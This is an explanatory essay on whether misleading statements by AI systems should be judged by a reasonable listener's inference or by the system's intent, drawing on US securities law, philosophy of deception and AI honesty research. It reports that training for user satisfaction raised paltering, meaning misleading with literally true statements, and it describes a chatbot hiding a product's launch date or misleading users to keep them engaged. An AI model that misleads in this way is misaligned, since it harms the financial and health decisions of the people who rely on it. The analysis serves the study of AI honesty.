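# Should misleading AI speech be judged by its effect on a reasonable listener or by the system's intent?

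## Two ways to judge whether a statement misleads

A true statement can still leave a listener believing something false. Lawyers, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what is wrong with such statements. Some fault the speaker for meaning to mislead or for saying something they did not believe, while others look at the gap between the facts and what a reasonable listener would take from the words. US securities law, which governs what companies tell investors, uses the second test to decide whether a statement is misleading. The disagreement matters for chatbots because people ask them about money, health and law, and it is hard to say what a chatbot meant.

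Suppose a customer asks the chatbot on a bank's website whether one of the bank's savings products is safe. The chatbot answers that the product "has never missed a payment". That is true, but the bank launched the product last month, so almost no payments have come due.

### The savings answer under three tests

On an intent-based definition, a speaker deceives only if it aims to cause a false belief. The savings answer is therefore deceptive only if the chatbot left out the launch date so that the customer would imagine a long record. If the omission had some other cause, the chatbot did not deceive the customer, however badly the customer fares. Anyone applying this definition has to know whether the system has aims and whether this one produced the answer.

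On a belief-based definition, a speaker lies if it asserts what it believes to be false, whatever its aim. To apply this definition, one needs to know only what the system believes about the sentence. The chatbot's sentence is true and the chatbot presumably represents it as true, so it did not lie, even if it had the launch date and withheld it on purpose. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, treat cases like this as proof that honesty requires more than saying what one believes. They borrow an example in which John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before.

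The belief-based definition could still cover this case if we counted the implied claim, that the product has a real track record, as part of what the chatbot asserted. But we would then have to work out what the words imply to the listener, which is nearly the same as applying the listener test.

The listener test judges a statement by what a reasonable recipient would understand from it in context. A saver who asks whether a product is safe and hears that it has a spotless payment record would presumably conclude that it had made a fair number of payments. It had not, so the answer misleads. Applying the test requires knowing the launch date, the customer's question, and whatever else was on the screen, along with some view of what an ordinary saver knows, but it doesn't require examining the model's internals. Context needs care because the same words would have misled nobody if the customer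 had asked whether the product had missed any payments since its launch last month.

A simpler option is to check only whether the statement is true. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed roughly this in *Truthful AI* (2021), arguing that a checker can compare a statement with the world without first settling what an AI system "believes". Their standard deliberately disregards how any particular listener reacts, and the savings answer passes it. They also wanted AI systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, but thought the idea too vague to enforce.

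### Where the answer comes from

A language model writes a reply one fragment at a time, choosing among continuations to which it assigns probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages of training that produce these probabilities. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it approximates the distribution of language in a very large body of text, which presumably includes many advertisements for savings products. In post-training, the developer refines the model. Commonly, people rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

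Neither stage requires anyone to decide what a bank customer should believe about a savings product, but the raters' preferences still have an influence. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that they also prefer answers that agree with them. A rater who does not know the launch date has no reason to rate the savings answer lower.

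Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured the effects of this kind of training. They compared small Llama models before and after training for user satisfaction, in a simulated shop where the assistant could have information about product features that the shopper could not see. Paltering, which means misleading with literally true statements, rose by 57.8%, and 48% more answers got the top satisfaction rating. Their standard example of paltering closely resembles the savings answer, with an assistant that mentions a fund's strong past returns and omits its high risks. The 57.8% figure is a poor guide to current chatbots because the models were small and are now old, another language model did the labelling, and the rise was only 7.9% on a broader set of advice scenarios. Still, rewarding answers that please people can produce true but misleading statements that nobody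 asked for.

Whether the chatbot intended to mislead depends on where one looks for the intention. Liang and colleagues use the term "effective intent" for the outcomes a system prioritises, and contrast this with an earlier proposal to look at what the designers intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that present AI agents have no intentions in the human sense and that the law should look to the people and companies using them.

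The wording of an answer is not enough to judge whether it misleads. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a model telling a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The model may lack accurate information, may have learned to agree with users, or may be pursuing an objective that a false belief would serve, such as keeping the user engaged. The output is identical in each case. The table below makes the same comparison for the savings answer and adds a case in which only the context changes.

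| What lay behind the savings answer | Intent-based definition | Belief-based definition | Listener test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot had no access to the launch date | No deception | No lie | Misleading |
| It had the date, but training on ratings had favoured reassuring answers | Unclear | No lie | Misleading |
| It had the date and omitted it to win the sale | Deception | No lie | Misleading |
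| The launch date stood in plain view beside the chat window | Depends on the aim | No lie | Probably not misleading |

Researchers can investigate a model's intent by varying its incentives to see whether its answers shift, reading the reasoning it writes before answering, or probing its internal representations. These methods require time and access that a bank customer does not have and a regulator may not have either.

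The top row is a problem for the listener test, because the chatbot fails for leaving out something it could not have known. Evans and colleagues met a similar problem with false statements and proposed the idea of a negligent falsehood, a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. The listener test could likewise count only statements that the system could feasibly have recognised as misleading. Even then the chatbot might fail, since a system that does not know how old a product is has little justification for citing its record as evidence of safety.

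### Lies, half-truths and errors

"Lie" here means asserting something the speaker believes to be false. Evans and colleagues define an AI lie differently, as a false statement that was strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. The savings answer is not a lie in either sense.

It is a half-truth, a statement that is literally true but misleads because it leaves out a qualifying fact. Companies may generally keep quiet about a good deal, but Langevoort (2025) presents the half-truth doctrine as a limit on that freedom, under which a company that speaks may not omit material facts needed to keep its statements from misleading. The US Supreme Court has held that a failure to disclose does not by itself violate the main anti-fraud rule on misleading statements, as Business Law Today's *The Dog That Didn’t Bark and the AI Program* recounts. By the same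 logic, a chatbot that declined to discuss the product's safety would not have told a half-truth, and the problem arises when it mentions the payment record.

Materiality is the requirement that the misstated or missing fact would matter to a reasonable recipient's decision. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) used a somewhat looser condition in *JANUS*, a test of how AI models present evidence. They kept a fact only if it could plausibly affect the recipient's decision. A savings product's launch date meets both conditions, while the bank's new logo meets neither. Schroeder (2026) describes a related idea, puffery, as claims so broad and general that no reasonable investor could rely on them. If the chatbot had called the product a wonderful way to save, that would have been puffery, but "never missed a payment" sounds like a fact one can check and rely on.

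Suppose instead that the chatbot says the product launched in 2015. If the bank's own database contains that wrong date and the chatbot repeats it, this is an honest error, a falsehood stated in good faith. If the chatbot had no date and generated a plausible one, it is a hallucination, a false output that a language model produces by error and presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They trace such errors partly to statistics. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays. They also blame scoring. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains when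 uncertain.

US securities fraud claims require scienter, a guilty state of mind that can be intent or, in most courts, recklessness. Unlike materiality, scienter concerns the speaker.

### Four uses of an honesty standard

People want honesty standards for different purposes, and a test that suits one may be useless for another.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company wants its Claude models to have, rules out false impressions created through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis". That seems to cover the savings answer. Yet the document defines deception as *attempting* to create false beliefs, so its standard is based on intent. This is reasonable in a text meant to shape what a model tries to do, but it is harder to use as a training target, because the developer has to reward or penalise actual answers. Rewarding statements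 that match the system's beliefs gives it an incentive to acquire convenient beliefs, which Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion. Rewarding listeners' satisfaction is no better, because misled customers are often satisfied. To train a system on the listener test, the developer would need raters who know the launch date.

An evaluator wants a measure that can be run on thousands of answers, often without access to the model's internals. Giannouris and colleagues gave 12 models sets of three favourable and three adverse facts, then compared each model's neutral summary with one it wrote on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to take up a financial product. They did not try to infer what the models believed. The models nearly always kept the adverse facts (98.5% of them with the goal, 99.6% without), but they moved the favourable ones forward and described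 the evidence more positively. Leaving out the launch date would have been unusual in that setting, though a chatbot answering a one-line question hasn't been given six facts and told to summarise them. Most evaluations would miss the savings answer. Of the 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed, all test for fabrication, nine test for omission, and three touch on true but misleading statements.

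The complaint about vagueness is most serious for product rules, because developers cannot comply with a standard if they cannot tell what it requires. A regulator could avoid this problem case by case, for instance by requiring any claim about a payment record to include the product's age, which would apply the listener test in advance to one kind of claim. A general rule is harder to write, since what a listener may reasonably expect depends on who is speaking. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that the social roles of AI systems are underspecified, so the norms of honesty that apply to them are also unclear. The savings chatbot, for example, could be seen as the customer's adviser or the bank's salesman, and people listen to the two differently.

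Legal liability determines who pays damages or is punished, so a speaker's state of mind can matter morally there in a way it does not in a benchmark. Ayres and Balkin reply that the best reasons for considering state of mind, human liberty and the fear of silencing people, do not apply to programs.

### The question

An AI system's statement could count as misleading because of what a reasonable recipient would understand from it in context, or because of what the system believed or intended. Whether anyone should be punished or made to pay damages is a separate question, and securities law treats it as one. It judges whether a statement is misleading by how a reasonable investor would understand it, and then usually requires scienter as well for a fraud claim. If the bank had boasted of the same spotless record to its shareholders, a court could find the statement misleading and still dismiss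 the fraud claim for lack of evidence that anyone at the bank knew it was misleading or was reckless about it. Someone who adopts only the listener test for AI has a definition of "misleading" but still has to decide what, if anything, should replace scienter when the speaker is a machine.

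## How securities law decides that a statement is misleading

To decide whether a company misled its investors, a US court starts with the exact words of the company's statement. It considers what a reasonable investor, a hypothetical person whom judges use as a standard, would have inferred from those words in context. It then compares that inference with the facts the company left out and considers whether those facts were important. Depending on which law they sue under, investors may also need evidence of what someone at the company was thinking.

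### The words, the inference and the missing fact

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, followed these steps closely in *Newtyn Partners, LP v. Alliance Data Sys. Corp* (2026). In 2021 Alliance Data Systems spun off a division called Loyalty, whose most valuable business was AIR MILES, a Canadian programme in which shops paid to give their customers reward points. Loyalty had to file a registration statement before the public could trade its shares. The statement listed "deep, long-standing relationships" with large businesses such as Sobeys among the company's strengths. Sobeys was a grocery chain and the programme's second-largest client. According to the investors who later sued, Sobeys had said early that year that it meant to leave by the end of 2022, and had then obtained a 50% cut in its annual fee in exchange for postponing the earliest date it could leave. The registration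 statement mentioned neither. When Loyalty announced in June 2022 that Sobeys was leaving, its shares fell 45% in a day, and it filed for bankruptcy the following March.

A 1995 statute on securities fraud cases required the investors to first identify each statement they objected to and explain why it was misleading. Part of their case failed at this step. They had objected to a slide that described a "stable client base", but the judges concluded that the phrase referred to another Loyalty business, which ran short promotions for retailers.

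The investors also argued that someone who read about a deep, long-standing relationship with Sobeys would infer that Sobeys would stay. The judges replied that the relationship was in fact long-standing and that investors expect companies to speak positively about their clients. Elsewhere, the same document warned that clients might leave and that losing any of the ten largest could reduce revenue. The judges concluded that no fair reader of these passages would have taken them as a promise about any one client.

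Companies are generally free not to disclose facts, and Loyalty benefited from this. The judges accepted that a savvy investor would have wanted to know that three other departing clients had been among the programme's ten largest. But Loyalty had never said who its ten largest clients were, so its silence did not make anything it had said misleading. Kaswell recounts in *The Dog That Didn’t Bark* that the Supreme Court illustrated the point in *Macquarie* (2024), its decision on silence, with the example of a child who eats a whole cake. The child tells his parents a half-truth if he says he had dessert, but not if he says nothing.

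The bank's chatbot would do worse than Loyalty on these steps, because it made a specific claim about missed payments that the launch date directly undercuts.

### How much the missing fact has to matter

The standard definition of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries, which owned 34% of TSC, wanted to buy all its assets. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a document recommending the deal, and a shareholder sued over what it left out. The appeals court had counted as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this threshold too low, because managers afraid of liability would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important. Courts still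 quote its formula, under which a reasonable investor would have to see the missing fact as having "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". The shareholder does not have to prove that the fact would have changed anyone's vote.

The same omission may be material in one setting and not in another, because a court weighs the missing fact against everything else the investor could see. The TSC document did not say that National's president chaired TSC's board. But it stated prominently that National had chosen five of the ten directors, so the Court declined to treat the omission as obviously important.

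*Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988) addressed the failure to disclose an event that might not happen. Basic had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although it had been meeting with its eventual buyer. Shareholders who sold before the truth came out missed the higher price that followed. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the *TSC* standard for Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and magnitude.

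The Court spoke of balancing an event's probability and magnitude, and multiplying them shows roughly how this works. Suppose a company's shares trade at $40 and there is a 10% chance that a buyer will pay $60. That chance is worth about $2 a share, or 5% of the price. A 90% chance of a legal bill costing 20 cents a share comes to 18 cents. An investor would therefore care much more about the unlikely takeover than about the nearly certain bill. Similarly, a chatbot that recommends a supplement could mislead by leaving out a very rare but fatal interaction with a common drug.

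Basic had asked for a simpler rule, under which merger talks become material only once the parties agree on price and structure. The Court refused, on the ground that a rule's convenience does not justify ignoring information that investors would find significant. It also refused to treat a fact as material merely because the company had falsely denied it, so a false statement about something trivial is not enough. (The decision is better known for letting investors presume that they relied on a misstatement through the market price.)

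### Where the speaker's state of mind returns

Securities law provisions differ in what a claimant must prove about the speaker's state of mind, even when their wording is nearly the same.

Part of Rule 10b-5 prohibits any practice that "operates or would operate as a fraud or deceit" on someone. Those words describe an effect. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that parts of the rule could arguably be read to cover people who misled others unintentionally, but it limited the rule to conduct with scienter. The Court relied partly on the rule's history, but more on the principle that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which wrote the rule, could not go further than the statute that authorized it.

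Section 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act of 1933 contains almost the same phrase about operating as a fraud or deceit. Yet in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the SEC need not prove scienter there, because the phrase concerns the effect on investors rather than anyone's culpability. It reached the same result for Section 17(a)(2), which covers obtaining money through untrue or misleading statements. *Culpability in Implied Private Actions Under § 17(a)*, a 1986 law review note, reads the decision as making negligence enough under both provisions. Courts treat such similar words differently because of the statutes behind them, not because of anything in the idea of a misleading statement.

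Section 11 of the 1933 Act lets people who buy shares issued under a misleading registration statement sue the company without proving intent, recklessness or even carelessness. They can also sue its directors and the underwriters who helped sell the shares, but these defendants can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

| Provision | Usual claimant | What matters about the defendant's state of mind or care | Main decisions |
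|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | Investors or the SEC | The claimant must prove scienter | *Hochfelder*; *Tellabs* on what investors must allege |
| Section 17(a)(2) and (3) | The SEC | Negligence is enough | *Aaron* |
| Section 11 | Buyers of shares issued under a registration statement | The issuing company is almost strictly liable; other defendants have a diligence defence | *Omnicare* |

Under Rule 10b-5, a court can dismiss a case for failing to show the required state of mind, or scienter, before the investors have seen the company's internal files. The Supreme Court's *Tellabs* decision (2007), as the Sixth Circuit restates it, requires judges to compare the guilty and innocent explanations of the alleged facts. The case goes ahead only if the inference of scienter is "cogent and at least as compelling" as any innocent one. Loyalty's investors failed this test as well. Sobeys had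 renegotiated its contract after threatening to leave, which suggested to the judges that its exit was not yet certain when the executives praised the relationship. For predictions and other "soft" information, the Sixth Circuit requires that the speaker knew the truth, so recklessness is not enough.

Someone suing over a chatbot's answer under such a rule would similarly have to show who knew what, which courts already find hard when the defendant is a company made up entirely of people. Section 11 avoids this problem, but Congress applied it to a formal document that companies have months to prepare and can have lawyers check. A company could hardly give the same attention to every answer a chatbot gives, so Section 11 does not by itself justify strict liability for chatbot answers.

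### "I think this is safe"

Chatbots often give opinions, and an opinion is partly a statement about the speaker's mind. The leading securities decision on opinions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers Dist. Council Constr. Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing home residents, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued under Section 11, without disputing that Omnicare was sincere. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But it sent the case back for the lower courts to consider whether Omnicare had misled investors about the basis for its opinion.

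There are thus two routes to liability, one of which depends on the speaker's sincerity. A chief executive who says she believes her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market is stating a fact about her own mind, and that statement is untrue if she knows that a competitor's are better. Investors who take this route therefore have to prove what she believed, even under a law that does not require scienter. They also have to show that she was wrong about the televisions. If her company's do have the highest resolution, she is not liable even if she thought she was lying, because the lie is unlikely to have harmed anyone.

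The other route depends on what a reasonable investor would assume about the opinion's basis. Someone who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" in a registration statement expects the company to have made a meaningful legal inquiry, and expects the opinion to fit what the company knew. If the company had consulted no lawyer, or its lawyers had advised the opposite, the statement could mislead even if the company sincerely believed it. But the investor does not expect unanimity. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer had doubts, the company could leave those doubts out. A precise opinion also implies more work than a vague one. An executive who says she believes there are 1.3 million televisions in the warehouse has presumably looked more carefully than one who says she believes there are enough.

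Suppose the bank's chatbot tells a saver, "I think this is safe." The sincerity route requires us to find out whether it thought so. A researcher might find that the model internally represented the product as risky, but people could still disagree about whether that counts as a belief. And if language models have no opinions at all, the route has the odd result that every "I think" from a chatbot is untrue, even when the advice is excellent.

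The basis route is easier to apply. A saver would probably assume that the chatbot had checked the product's terms and found no serious warning. If the operator keeps logs, they can show which documents the system retrieved before it answered. If the system retrieved nothing about the product, or retrieved a regulator's warning and left it out, the answer was misleading. If it found six favourable audits and one anonymous complaint, it could probably leave out the complaint. Logs are less helpful when an answer draws on what the model learned in training, because it is hard to trace a sentence to particular training texts.

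It is less clear how much a saver may reasonably assume. The U.S. Supreme Court stressed that registration statements are formal documents, in which investors rightly do not expect off-the-cuff judgements. A chat reply that arrives in two seconds seems off-the-cuff. But the Court also drew on older common-law cases in which an opinion implied more because the speaker had special knowledge that the listener lacked. A bank's own chatbot seems to have such knowledge of the bank's products, while a general-purpose chatbot seems to have less.

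Justice Scalia agreed with the majority about sincerity but not about what an opinion implies about its basis. He argued that people who rely on an expert also rely on the expert's judgement of how much investigation is enough. He thought an expert's opinion implies only that the speaker considered the basis sufficient, and that "in my estimation" already tells the listener that the speaker is not certain. He feared that investors who lost money could always call the investigation inadequate afterwards. That worry is reasonable for companies, but his test would be hard to apply to a chatbot, because a court would have to decide whether the system considered its basis sufficient, which is another question about its mind. The majority's test requires only a record of what the system consulted and some view of what listeners expect.

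The majority also let speakers avoid liability by disclosing the basis of an opinion or making clear how tentative it is. The chatbot could say that it had read only the product page and did not know when the product launched. A permanent notice that AI can make mistakes would presumably help less, because it appears under well-founded answers and guesses alike. Still, the judges in Loyalty's case gave weight to fairly general warnings.

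### How predictable the test is

Omnicare objected that inquiring into the basis of opinions would be "hopelessly amorphous". The Court answered that many legal rules depend on what a reasonable person would think, and that courts had applied this kind of test for decades "with no apparent trouble".

The *TSC* case is less reassuring. Its shareholders had read that they were getting a "substantial premium" over the market value of their shares. At the latest prices printed in the document, the premium on the common shares was 22%. But part of the payment was in warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. An investment bank had valued the warrants at $3.50 each when their market price was $5.25, and at the bank's value the premium was only 2%. The appeals court ruled without a trial that omitting this valuation was misleading. The companies replied that the premium was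 14% even at the lower warrant value, using share prices from the day they set the terms. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this reply and left the matter for a trial. The parties did not dispute the arithmetic, but they disagreed about which calculation a reasonable shareholder would have made and whether the difference would have mattered to that shareholder.

Appeals courts also disagree with each other. Facebook told investors that improper access to user data could harm its business, when it allegedly knew that such access had already occurred in the Cambridge Analytica affair. Langevoort recounts that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for the investors in 2023. The dissenting judge thought that no reasonable investor would take such a warning to mean that no serious breach had occurred. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case and then dismissed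 it without deciding. In Loyalty's case, the Sixth Circuit took a view much like the dissenter's, holding that a warning that something may happen does not by itself imply that it has not happened yet.

The Sixth Circuit did try to make the test more definite. It held that a statement cannot be a misleading half-truth if the words and the omitted facts are on different "levels of generality", and that the omitted facts need a "reasonably close fit" with what the company said. In an earlier case, a tyre maker that expressed confidence in the safety of its tyres had to disclose evidence that they were unsafe. Loyalty, by contrast, could leave out the fee cut because its talk of deep relationships was too general to convey anything about the terms of Sobeys' contract. *Sixth Circuit Clarifies When ‘Half Truths’ Are Actionable* (Ervine, 2026) explains that *Macquarie* had left open whether an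 omitted fact need only concern the same subject as the statement or must also match its specificity. *Half Truths Fraud by Omission Under the Federal Securities Laws* (Katten, 2026) describes the Sixth Circuit's decision as the first known ruling on the question in that form.

The savings answer would probably still count as a half-truth under the close-fit rule, because a claim about missed payments is about as specific as the date of the first payment. But the rule would not cover puffery, so a system trained to follow it might learn to be vague, and vague compliments can also reassure a saver.

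The ruling is also weaker evidence of how listeners understand words than it seems. The judges conceded that "deep" and "long-standing" hint at some continuity, and that it might be difficult to choose between the two sides' readings based on the sentence alone. They counted this difficulty against the investors, who had to meet the strict pleading rules for fraud. An evaluator of AI systems isn't bound by those rules and might reasonably have decided the other way. Because the case ended before trial, the court heard no evidence of how investors had actually read the document.

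*Doing Things With Half-Truths* (Azmat, August 2025) argues that securities courts identify half-truths by a mechanical method that does not fit the way language works. The Supreme Court distinguishes "pure" omissions from "impure" ones, and what a company literally says from what it implies. Azmat considers these distinctions irrelevant distractions that let companies mislead investors through careful wording. He would treat a disclosure as an action with a purpose and ask whether the company intentionally concealed a material fact. This approach may work for companies, whose executives can testify about what they were doing, but for a chatbot it would bring back the question of intent that the listener test was supposed to avoid.

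Langevoort also thinks that courts read too narrowly, but his remedy does not depend on intent. He complains that many courts interpret individual words and sentences, although corporate disclosure works more like a conversation in which a company files a report and analysts then question its executives. He defends the half-truth doctrine with an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice, that people with grounds for trust expect cooperation. Someone who gives a visitor accurate directions to a restaurant, knowing that it is closed, has failed to cooperate. This is his answer to the objection that a sensible person dealing with a self-interested stranger should assume nothing beyond the literal words. Langevoort would presume cooperation when companies speak to investors and make the company responsible for the whole truth, especially where listeners have no practical way to check that they have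 heard everything.

In *Macquarie*, a company that stored fuel oil did not tell investors that a new international limit on sulphur threatened the market for one kind of that oil. The Supreme Court treated this as pure silence. Langevoort asks us to suppose that the company's report had discussed two other threats. Investors would then assume that the list was complete, because the SEC requires companies to report every known trend that is reasonably likely to affect their results. Similarly, a buyer who hears about two planned roads near a property assumes that there is no third. But a claim that the report was misleading would probably fail under the Sixth Circuit's close-fit rule, because the missing threat has little to do with the two in the report.

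The same problem would arise if a saver asked a chatbot for the main risks of a product and it listed two but left out the worst. Every sentence could be true, and none need be about the missing risk, but the list would still be a misleading answer to the question. Because chatbots mostly answer questions, a court or evaluator that read their sentences one at a time would miss many misleading answers. Unlike most investors, a saver can ask a follow-up question, which somewhat weakens Langevoort's case for making the speaker responsible for the whole truth. But this helps only savers who suspect an omission, and the list gives them no reason to suspect one.

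## Definitions of deception with and without intention

Courts in securities cases can decide whether a statement misleads without considering what the speaker intended. Most philosophers who write about deception reserve "deceive" for someone who means to create a false belief, and use "mislead" for anyone who creates one, on purpose or by accident. Others think deception needs no intention, and biologists describe insects as deceptive without supposing they intend anything. AI researchers have used both kinds of definition.

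### The traditional definition

One dictionary definition of deceiving is causing someone to believe what is false. James Edwin Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), explains why most philosophers find this too broad. A white object that looks red in a certain light would count as deceiving us. Steffi would also count as deceiving Paul if she told him about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and he thought she meant C. S. Lewis. The traditional definition excludes both cases by requiring that the deceiver cause the false belief intentionally and know or believe that it is false.

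This definition does not require a false statement, or any statement at all. Someone can deceive a thief by packing a bag as though leaving on holiday. The savings answer would also qualify, given the right motive. But the attempt has to succeed. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, imagines an estate agent who lies about the quality of a parquet floor to a customer who happens to be a carpenter. The agent has lied but has not deceived anyone. Applying the traditional definition therefore requires knowing what the speaker intended and what this particular listener came to believe, whereas the listener test requires only a judgment about what a reasonable listener would have believed.

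Logicians have tried to define lying precisely. Under the definition that Heidenreich considers the most comprehensive, the agent lies if it tells the customer something, believes it to be false, and intends the customer to believe it. This definition is intent-based because of the third condition. Another definition in his review requires only the first two conditions, which makes it belief-based.

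Some philosophers would relax the condition about the deceiver's belief. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Thomas Carson would say that Michael deceived her, because on his definition the deceiver only has to lack the belief that the claim is true. This change would make the definition easier to apply to language models, since we would no longer have to show that a chatbot believed a savings product was risky. But we would still have to show that it was trying to convince the customer of something.

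### Deceiving without meaning to

The philosophers Chisholm and Feehan, whose 1977 work Mahon discusses at length, described eight kinds of deception and held that all of them can be unintentional. In each kind, the deceiver either causes or merely allows the victim to acquire or keep a false belief, or to lose or fail to gain a true belief.

They called the cases involving true beliefs "negative" deception. If I hide part of a newspaper so that you won't read about a distant earthquake, I have deceived you in this sense, even though you believe nothing false. Critics reply that I have only kept you uninformed. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. Securities law makes a similar distinction when it permits silence but not half-truths.

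A definition this broad is hard to use as a standard for chatbots. If allowing someone to keep a false belief counts as deception, even when unintentional, then a chatbot deceives every user whose mistakes it fails to correct, including mistakes it could not have noticed. A definition that doesn't require intent needs some other criterion to distinguish deception from accident.

Biologists have a candidate for a definition of deception that doesn't require intention. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, note that fireflies and butterflies mislead predators and prey even though they can't form intentions about anyone's beliefs. They accept a view, which they credit to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, that a signal is deceptive if it misleads the receiver and the sender benefits from misleading it. The benefit explains why the signal is not an accident. An animal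 that gives a false alarm call may frighten its rivals away from food, and natural selection will then tend to preserve the habit.

Training could play the same role for a chatbot. If raters score reassuring half-truths highly, the developer reinforces them, and later half-truths are not accidental even if nothing in the system intends them. The benefit to the sender is harder to identify, because the bank makes the sale and the chatbot gets nothing. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, avoid some of this difficulty by defining deception in terms of whether a state has the *function* of causing misinformation. They do not require it to benefit the deceiver directly.

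Fallis and Lewis also wanted to improve on Skyrms's account of misleading signals, which counts a signal as misleading if it raises the probability of any false possibility. Suppose a ball is hidden under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find nothing. The chance that the ball is under the first cup rises from a third to a half, as does the chance for the second. One of these possibilities is false, so by Skyrms's rule the empty cup has misled you, even though you have learned something. Fallis and Lewis propose instead that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. This amounts to a listener test in mathematical form, and it resembles belief misalignment, a measure some AI researchers use in experiments.

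Martínez criticises the functional approach in *Deception as cooperation*, where he argues that Skyrms's theory and others like it classify some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

### A game with a weak army

Intentions are easier to identify in a simple game than in a chatbot. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) use a version of the traditional definition of deception from earlier work that refers only to how agents behave. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim was false. Roughly, it intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to another strategy once that outcome was guaranteed. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the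 claim, and the first agent does not believe it.

They apply this to a war game with two players, a signaller and an observer. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which it is. The signaller either defends or retreats, and the observer sees this and decides whether to attack. The observer gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise. The signaller gets 2 points if the observer doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. A weak signaller therefore gets 3 points for retreating and 2 for defending if the observer doesn't attack, and 1 point for retreating and 0 for defending if the observer does.

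| A weak signaller's choice | If the observer attacks | If the observer does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 0 | 2 |
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |

For any fixed action by the observer, a weak signaller gets one more point by retreating than by defending. But the observer attacks if and only if the signaller retreats, so a weak signaller gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating. It therefore defends, and so does a strong signaller. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

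If the observer were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and collect 3 points. It takes the less suitable action only because the observer would otherwise attack, so by the definition it intends to prevent the attack. The observer acts just as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked had it seen weakness. It therefore counts as falsely believing that the signaller is strong.

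The last condition is that the signaller does not believe it is strong. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour does not depend on its strength. By the behavioural definition, it therefore believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak, even though it has just observed that it is weak. All three conditions hold, so Sahbane and colleagues conclude that a weak signaller deceives the observer.

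A listener test gives a different answer. Before the signaller moves, a reasonable observer thinks there is a 90% chance that it is strong. Strong and weak signallers both defend every time, so the chance that a defender is strong is still 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%. The observer has learned nothing, true or false. Fallis and Lewis describe a signal sent in every state as "simply uninformative".

### Why the two tests disagree

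Part of the disagreement is about what the observer believes. Under the behavioural definition, an observer who estimates a 90% chance that the signaller is strong counts as believing it is strong, because the observer has only two options and chooses the one that suits a strong opponent. But people often act on a likely assumption without being sure of it. Someone who boards a plane acts as though it will land safely, without being mistaken about the small risk that it won't. Likewise, the observer could correctly say, if asked, that one defender in ten is weak.

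The tests also use different baselines. The listener test compares the observer's estimate after the signal with its estimate before. The formal definition compares the signaller's actual strategy with an honest one, in which weak signallers retreat and so reveal that they are weak. The observer would always choose correctly and score 1 point if signallers were honest. If they always defend, it averages 0.9, the same as if it saw no signal. By defending, the weak signaller therefore leaves the observer worse off than honest signalling would, but no worse off than if there were no signal. Chisholm and Feehan could call this negative deception, since it stops the observer from gaining a true belief.

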